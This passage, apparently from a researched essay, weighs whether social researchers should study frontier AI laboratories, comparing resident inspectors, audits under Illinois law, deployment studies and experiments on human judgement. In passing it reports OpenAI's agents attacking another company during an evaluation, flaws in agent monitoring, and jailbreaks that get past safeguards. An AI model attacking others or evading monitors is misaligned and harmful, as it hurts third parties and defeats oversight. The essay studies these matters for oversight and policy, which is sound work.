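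Kalkar and colleagues would make less public than Charnock and colleagues would. The company and the licensing body would receive the full report, while the public would get a structured statement of what the evaluators had examined, the overall result and its limits. That may be enough for a customer who wants to know whether a product passed, but it would frustrate anyone studying how laboratories make decisions, because an account of why managers ignored a warning might never become public. Kalkar and colleagues would also publish anonymous findings pooled across evaluations, but there are so few frontier laboratories that readers could often guess which one was meant.

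California passed a law in September 2026 for recognising verification organisations, but it doesn't require any developer to use one. Illinois will require large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028. Those audits will check compliance with the law's requirements, so they may miss the kind of drift that happened at NASA without anyone breaking the rules.

### Inspectors who stay

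Other industries have long had outsiders on site. Charnock and colleagues note that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two resident inspectors at every nuclear power plant, and that a federal banking regulator keeps examiners permanently at banks with assets of more than $500 billion. In the AI Now Institute's *After OpenAI's Bots Went Rogue, Watchdogs Were Kept on a Short Leash*, Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's chief scientist and a former OpenAI employee, argues that if outsiders can get access to nuclear and aircraft systems, whose makers also have secrets to protect, they can get access to AI systems.

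Someone who stays for a long time learns what a normal week looks like and can notice when it changes. They can check whether a repair still works six months later. They are also much more likely to be present when something important happens. If a company holds one release meeting every 60 days, a six-day visit at a random time has a 10% chance of including one, and a three-week visit has a 35% chance. A four-month stay would include two. A company can brief its staff before a short visit, but it would find it hard to keep up a false impression for a year.

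Nuclear inspectors and bank examiners also have legal authority, so a bank can't send its examiners away for asking awkward questions. An AI company can choose not to renew a pilot. METR's footnote suggests how much this matters. Its investigators spent only six days at OpenAI, which is little time to form attachments, but the prospect of being invited back still affected how they wrote.

Over a longer stay, evaluators may also come to share the company's view. They rely on its staff to explain things, eat lunch with them, and may hope to work there one day. For this reason, some senior US bank examiners must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised, and the nuclear regulator rotates its inspectors. Charnock and colleagues suggest similar rules for AI, and that colleagues outside the company regularly review the evaluators' findings. Rotation is difficult because each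 newcomer has to learn the company's systems and few people are qualified to do the job.

A ban on taking a job wouldn't prevent the slower change of outlook that Gusterson went through at Livermore. To detect this change, a researcher at an AI company could list everything that seemed alarming in the first week, and a colleague outside the company could ask about each item six months later. If a worry had faded although nobody had fixed the problem or found new evidence, the researcher might have come to see things as the staff did, and could then try to work out how.

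## The arguments for and against giving this research priority

A sociologist who spends a year inside an AI company can't spend that year running experiments or studying hospitals that use AI. Whether that is the best use of the year depends partly on what earlier studies achieved.

| Study | Method | Access | Time taken | What it could detect | Decision it changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaughan on Challenger | Historical ethnography | Files opened by a commission | Ten years | Gradual acceptance of a danger | The Columbia investigators' conclusions |
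| Gusterson at Livermore | Ethnography | Staff, but no secrets | Nine years to the book | Why designers felt in control | None known |
| Ahmed and colleagues on the safety community | Reading forums, papers and contests | Public | About two years | What a community rewards | None known |
| Ali and colleagues on ethics staff | Interviews, some observation | From outside the companies | About a year | Gaps between policy and practice | None known |
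| Szymanski and colleagues on a chatbot team | Ethnography | Meetings, messages and documents | Twelve weeks | Gradual changes in how a team evaluates | None known |
| METR at Anthropic | Technical testing | Inside, for one system | Three weeks | Flaws in the monitoring of agents | Anthropic acted on some findings |
| METR at OpenAI | Transcripts and interviews | Inside, for seven agreed questions | Six days | What agents did and why | None known |

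The quickest known change at an AI company came from a technical test. That isn't surprising, because when a monitoring system has a flaw, the team responsible for it can fix the flaw and check the repair. If a sociologist finds that objections are weakened as they are passed up to the leadership, it may be nobody's job to fix the problem, and the people best placed to fix it may be the ones who weakened the objections.

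"None known" is weak evidence of no effect, since managers rarely announce which study changed their minds. Influence can also be indirect. Navaie presents the proposed rules for AI safety research partly as a response to Ahmed and colleagues, who described the community's reliance on trust and reputation but set no minimum standards.

### The case for putting it first

No published author appears to argue explicitly that studying AI laboratories is the most useful thing social researchers could do about catastrophic risk, so the case for it has to draw on narrower statements. Barkett and colleagues write that organisations have received far less attention than the dangers of the models. Deng and colleagues want research on how frontier laboratories work, because the speed of these laboratories and the high stakes may create problems that older technology companies don't have. In *Science*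 in 2023, Lazar and Nelson called the technical agenda for AI safety inadequate and asked for a sociotechnical approach, which could include almost any of the work in this field. The *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* includes support for whistleblowers at AI companies, but as one topic among others, such as legal liability and public deliberation.

The best argument for giving this research priority is that only a few companies decide how models are trained, safeguarded and released. A better release process at one of them would affect everyone who uses its models, and it would take effect early enough to matter. If a model can help someone make a pathogen, a hospital's careful use of the same model won't prevent that. For harms like this, the developer's choices are the main ones that cover every user.

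Few people study those choices. Silva and Oduro found that of 2,182 safety papers, about 1% (roughly 22) study people and 0.4% (roughly nine) audit a system, compared with 761 on interpretability. Most of the workplace studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed concerned older kinds of machine learning, so even the research on ethics teams provides little evidence about companies that build general-purpose models. One more researcher should learn more in a nearly empty field than in a crowded one, but this field is nearly empty partly because the companies control access, and a newcomer would face the same problem. The figures also show that research on users and deployed systems is just as neglected.

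Social researchers have relevant skills. Vaughan, for example, worked out what NASA's engineers meant by "acceptable risk" after a presidential commission had misread the term. But some people with those skills don't share the goal of reducing catastrophic risk from AI. Kroll and colleagues, for instance, know the literature on industrial disasters very well but reject the focus on catastrophe from AI itself. A funder who counted every sociologist of technology as a potential recruit would therefore overestimate how many are available.

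### What auditors will need to know

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all regulate how frontier developers manage severe risks, but only the Illinois law requires independent audits (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). This limits the demand the laws seem to create for social research that could tell auditors what a failing safety process looks like.

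California requires large developers to publish a framework describing their internal governance controls and to disclose whether outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments. According to the law firm ZwillGen, developers may redact these disclosures to protect trade secrets or security. A sociologist could help the public read such documents more critically, but that is a smaller job than training auditors who can question staff and ask for files.

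Illinois goes much further. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* explains that each large developer must hire an auditor every year from 2028, and that the auditor can have no financial interest in the company beyond a fee that doesn't depend on the result. The company must give the auditor everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it publishes, according to Wilson Sonsini. The auditor then reports whether the company has substantially complied with the law, explains each deviation and assesses the company's internal controls.

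Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) says that auditors must show competence, including technical expertise in the safety of frontier models, but its summary of the law mentions no equivalent requirement for experience of studying organisations. Yet the frameworks they audit must cover internal governance and the risks of using models internally, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. An auditor can easily confirm that a safety group met before a release, but will find it much harder to establish whether the group's doubts reached the person who approved the release.

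Social researchers could write a guide to this for auditors. An auditor might choose one objection, find the message in which someone first raised it, and compare that message with every later version up to the final decision. The Illinois law may also produce useful records. Davis Wright Tremaine reports that large developers must run an anonymous channel for employees' concerns, send monthly updates to the employees who raise them, and give officers and directors a quarterly summary. Suppose staff submitted 12 reports in one quarter and the summary described three. The other nine might be trivial, but if four of them concerned the same dangerous ability, the directors would have missed a pattern. Auditors might be able to demand the original reports, depending on what counts as reasonably necessary.

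Ziosi and colleagues find that guidance on how to use the results of risk analysis in a safety case is still underdeveloped. Filling this gap calls for a few months' work on audit methods more than a long ethnography. Experienced auditors and safety engineers could do much of it, though it would help to have someone on the team who has watched objections get dropped.

### Whether money decides anyway

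Perhaps AI companies release models because of competition and the need to repay investors, and the habits of their safety teams hardly matter. Davies, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) describe a discouraging example from social media in *Social Science Is Necessary for Operationalizing Socially Responsible Foundation Models*. Internal studies at Facebook and Instagram found that simple changes to their algorithms could reduce harm to teenagers' mental health, but the changes also reduced advertising revenue. The company closed the teams that had done the research and never adopted the changes at scale.

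This is worse than failing to understand a problem, because the company had employed the right researchers and they had found both the harm and a partial remedy. An AI company under similar pressure could praise a sociologist's report and still release the model.

But commercial pressure doesn't determine every decision. Under the same budget, NASA stopped launches to fix some faults but kept flying with others, and finding out why requires studying the organisation. People outside the company may also read the research. Davies and colleagues report that social media companies' failure to deal with the harm to teenagers damaged their brands and brought closer regulatory oversight. The threat of similar consequences also helps staff who are already arguing for caution inside a company.

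The objection is therefore strongest against research that only the company will read. If researchers find that leaders hear every warning but reject those that would be too expensive to act on, a regulator would have good evidence for setting a limit that applies to every competitor. The finding would be useful even though it confirmed the sceptics' view of what drives the decisions.

### Fieldwork and short-lived teams

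An AI company can replace a model or break up a team before a researcher has finished studying it. One academic told Bo and colleagues that a field study may take ten times as long and be smaller in scale. Another said that a colleague who ran large studies with human participants wanted to go back to benchmarks, where "you can spend a few months and get a good result".

The review by Deng and colleagues gives some idea of how quickly such research goes out of date. Before 2023, companies often tested for unfairness only because one employee cared or there had been a public scandal, whereas later studies more often describe established procedures. But practitioners still complained in 2025 of too little time, too few staff and leaders who resisted anything that delayed a launch. The comparison is rough because the studies covered different companies, but it suggests that findings about pressure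 and authority stay accurate longer than findings about tools and job titles.

Researchers can also follow people instead of teams. One study in the review interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. Interviewers who did this with safety researchers could continue through reorganisations and moves to rival companies, and could ask people why they had changed their minds. Researchers could also follow a single release from the first dangerous-capability test to the launch. That might take only months, although one release could easily be unusual.

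### Researchers as decoration

A company may invite a sociologist mainly to look transparent, and the visit could also protect it in court. Deng and colleagues describe how American employers set up human resources procedures in response to anti-discrimination law, and how courts came to treat those procedures as evidence of diligence even where the underlying practices had not changed. After an accident, an AI company's lawyers might cite a resident researcher as similar evidence.

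A researcher who left and explained why would embarrass a company that wants this credit. That gives the researcher some leverage, but only if the contract allows them to publish and to say which meetings and documents the company kept from them. A researcher who can't get those terms should probably turn down the invitation and study the company from outside by interviewing its staff.

Even a visit to a company with poor motives can have some value. *Safety culture for AI is important*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that audits are most useful where people already make safety a priority, but that they may help in the near term by making a lack of safety common knowledge. Employees who each thought they were alone in worrying might then act together. A published ethnography could do the same if the company couldn't remove the unflattering parts.

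### Findings that arrive too late

Diane Vaughan's study of the Challenger disaster influenced the people who investigated the Columbia disaster, but by then both crews had died. AI changes much faster than the shuttle did, so an AI lab may make a dangerous decision before a similar study of it is published.

A researcher who starts in January 2027 might spend six months negotiating access, a year doing fieldwork and nine months writing and clearing the text. The study would then come out in April 2029, more than a year after Illinois's audit requirement takes effect. A four-month interview project that needed no company's permission could be finished by May 2027, in time to influence how auditors plan their work.

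The research that Barkett and colleagues propose is closer to the second kind, since they can track policy revisions and compare former employees' testimony without being given access to a company. They recommend that companies hold a "pre-mortem" before a release, in which staff imagine that it has gone badly and work out which decisions could have led to that outcome. A social researcher could run one in an afternoon and give the results to leaders before they decided whether to go ahead. The exercise would reveal less about how people behave than a year of observation would, and staff who feared their managers might leave out the most likely chain of events.

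Anyone who expects the most dangerous releases within two years should favour this quicker work. A long ethnography makes more sense for someone who expects companies to keep making such decisions for a decade, because its account of how they come to accept a danger could still be useful after the models it describes are no longer in use.

### Studying AI after release

Answering these objections shows only that the research could be useful. To deserve priority, it also has to be better than other work the same people could do.

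One alternative is to study what AI systems do once people are using them. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 9,439 papers on generative AI from five leading companies and six American universities, dated January 2020 to March 2025. A keyword search of titles and abstracts identified only 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities' papers as work on high-stakes uses and harms, including medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. After adjusting for shared authorship, the study counted six company papers and 16 university papers on behavioural risks such as persuasion and sycophancy, and none on addiction to chatbots or relationships with them.

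The 4% figure may overstate the gap. It is a share of all generative AI papers, including those on how to make models work better, so it doesn't mean that 96% of safety research ignores these subjects. The keywords could also miss relevant work, since a paper on medical advice counted as medical only if its title or abstract included a term such as "hospital" or "clinician". Bo and colleagues have since noted an increase in large experiments on emotional reliance and sycophancy. Still, six papers is very few for five companies of this size.

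Strauss and colleagues blame the neglect on commercial incentives and an ideology focused on existential risk. They also point out that the companies hold the necessary data and have little reason to publish unflattering results. They propose giving approved academics limited samples, giving accredited auditors more under confidentiality agreements, and empowering regulators to demand the rest. Companies that shared data would need some protection from lawsuits.

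Usage logs have advantages over fieldwork because they record what happened without relying on anyone's memory, and several teams can check the same data. Strauss and colleagues think the logs could reveal early signs of "catastrophic jailbreaks", which are ways of getting past a model's safeguards that could lead to very serious harm. But most of the harms they list are not catastrophic, and research on released products would miss some of the most worrying events, such as the attack by OpenAI's agents on another company during an evaluation. Logs are also no easier to get access to than meetings, because the companies control both.

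### Experiments on human judgement

*AI safety needs social scientists* (2019), by Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell of OpenAI, proposes a different job for social scientists, helping with methods that train AI systems on people's judgements. People's answers can be unreliable. For instance, their opinion of how wrong an action is can depend on whether the question includes the word "morally".

One of the methods was debate, in which two AI systems argue and a person decides who is right. Researchers hoped this would help people judge questions too hard for them to answer alone. Language models in 2019 were too weak to argue well about complicated moral questions, so Irving and Askell suggested that people play the debaters. If the judges kept siding with debaters who lied persuasively, researchers would know the method had a problem before relying on it to control a more capable system.

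Models can now make arguments, so there is less need for people to stand in for them in experiments. Human judges still matter wherever people make the final decision. Bo and colleagues observe that research on how to supervise very capable models involves people as part of the evaluation process, but does not study them. Psychologists can therefore still run good experiments, such as assigning judges to two procedures at random, measuring which group makes fewer mistakes, and repeating the test with a newer model. The result could lead directly to a change in how a company trains or checks its systems.

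For someone who can run such experiments, doing so may well be a better use of a year than observing meetings. The evidence would be stronger, and engineers would know how to use it. Research on organisations would still be needed, because even the best judging procedure is useless if managers skip it to meet a launch date.

The two kinds of work also compete for people less than they seem to. Irving and Askell asked for experimental psychologists, cognitive scientists, economists, political scientists and social psychologists, with neuroscience and law as adjacent fields, but didn't list sociology or anthropology. An ethnographer might be a mediocre experimenter, and vice versa, so the two kinds of work compete mostly for funding and the attention of the companies' technical staff.

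### Banks, hospitals and other users of AI

There is also a case for sending social researchers to the organisations that deploy AI. A developer can't test a model in every setting, and the same model may be harmless when it drafts letters for a bank but dangerous when it can move the bank's money. It is people at the bank who can see the difference, and they decide what data an AI agent can reach and which of its actions need approval.

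Older industries spread responsibility in this way. In 2011, US bank regulators issued guidance that banks should manage the risks of the financial models they use, including those they buy from others. Airlines run their own safety programmes rather than leaving safety entirely to aircraft manufacturers. By analogy, work on AI safety should continue after a model leaves the laboratory.

A product that a business builds on another company's model may lack some of the safeguards in that company's own app. Strauss and colleagues point out that there is little or no published research on how many of these businesses add their own safeguards, or how well they do it. Social researchers could find out by visiting a sample of them. Many would have fewer secrets than a frontier laboratory and might be easier to get into.

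Research on organisations that deploy AI, such as utilities, would probably prevent more ordinary harm than a study of release meetings at Anthropic, but its effect on catastrophic risk is less certain. A utility that limits what its AI agents can do protects its own network and perhaps its neighbours', which could matter a great deal if many utilities depend on the same model. But even if every utility did this, someone else could still use that model to design a weapon. There are also thousands of deploying organisations, so improving one changes much less than improving a frontier developer. Research on developers is therefore better suited to reducing risks that come from a model's abilities, while research on deployers is better suited to reducing risks that come from the permissions people give it.

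### What a study would be worth to a board

Whether any particular study deserves the money depends on what someone would do with the answer. All the numbers in this example are invented.

A company's board thinks there is a 30% chance that managers are filtering out safety objections before they reach leadership. It can pay for a study that detects filtering 70% of the time when it exists and falsely detects it 20% of the time when it doesn't. In 100 companies like this one, 30 would have filtering, and the study would detect it in 21 of them. It would also falsely detect filtering in 14 of the other 70. A positive result would be correct in 21 of 35 cases, which raises the board's estimate to 60%. Of the 65 companies with a negative result, 9 would have filtering, so the estimate falls to about 14%.

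Suppose the board could fix the problem for $4 million by setting up a separate reporting line, and that unfixed filtering would cost the company $10 million. It should pay for the fix only if it thinks filtering is more than 40% likely. At 30% it would do nothing, with an expected loss of $3 million. With the study, it would act on a positive result and do nothing after a negative one:

| | Chance | Cost | Expected cost |
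|---|---|---|---|
| Positive result, board pays for the fix | 35% | $4 million | $1.4 million |
| Negative result, filtering exists anyway | 9% | $10 million | $0.9 million |
| Negative result, no filtering | 56% | Nothing | Nothing |
| Total | 100% | | $2.3 million |

The study saves $0.7 million on average, so the board should pay up to that amount for it. If the fix cost only $1 million, the board should buy it at any probability above 10%. It would then buy the fix whatever the study found, so the study would be worthless. If the fix cost $7 million, even a positive result wouldn't justify buying it, and the study would also be worthless. The study can change the board's decision only if the probability above which the board would buy the fix lies between 14% and 60%.

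The quality of access matters just as much. If a company kept the researcher away from contested decisions, the study might detect filtering only 30% of the time. With the same rate of false alarms, a positive result would raise the estimated probability of filtering from 30% to just 39%. The board in the original example would still do nothing, so a visit arranged for show would have no value to it as evidence.

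Real studies can be worth more than this calculation implies. A good ethnographer would find out where objections get lost, which could make the fix cheaper or more effective, and a regulator might act on a result that the board ignored. Real studies can also be worth less, because nobody has measured how often such researchers detect real filtering or report it where there is none.

If filtering could contribute to a catastrophe that costs vastly more than $10 million, a 14% chance is far too high to ignore, and the board should pay for a separate reporting line without waiting for the study. The study would be more useful for a decision in which both options are expensive, such as whether to delay every major release by three months until outsiders have reviewed the objections.
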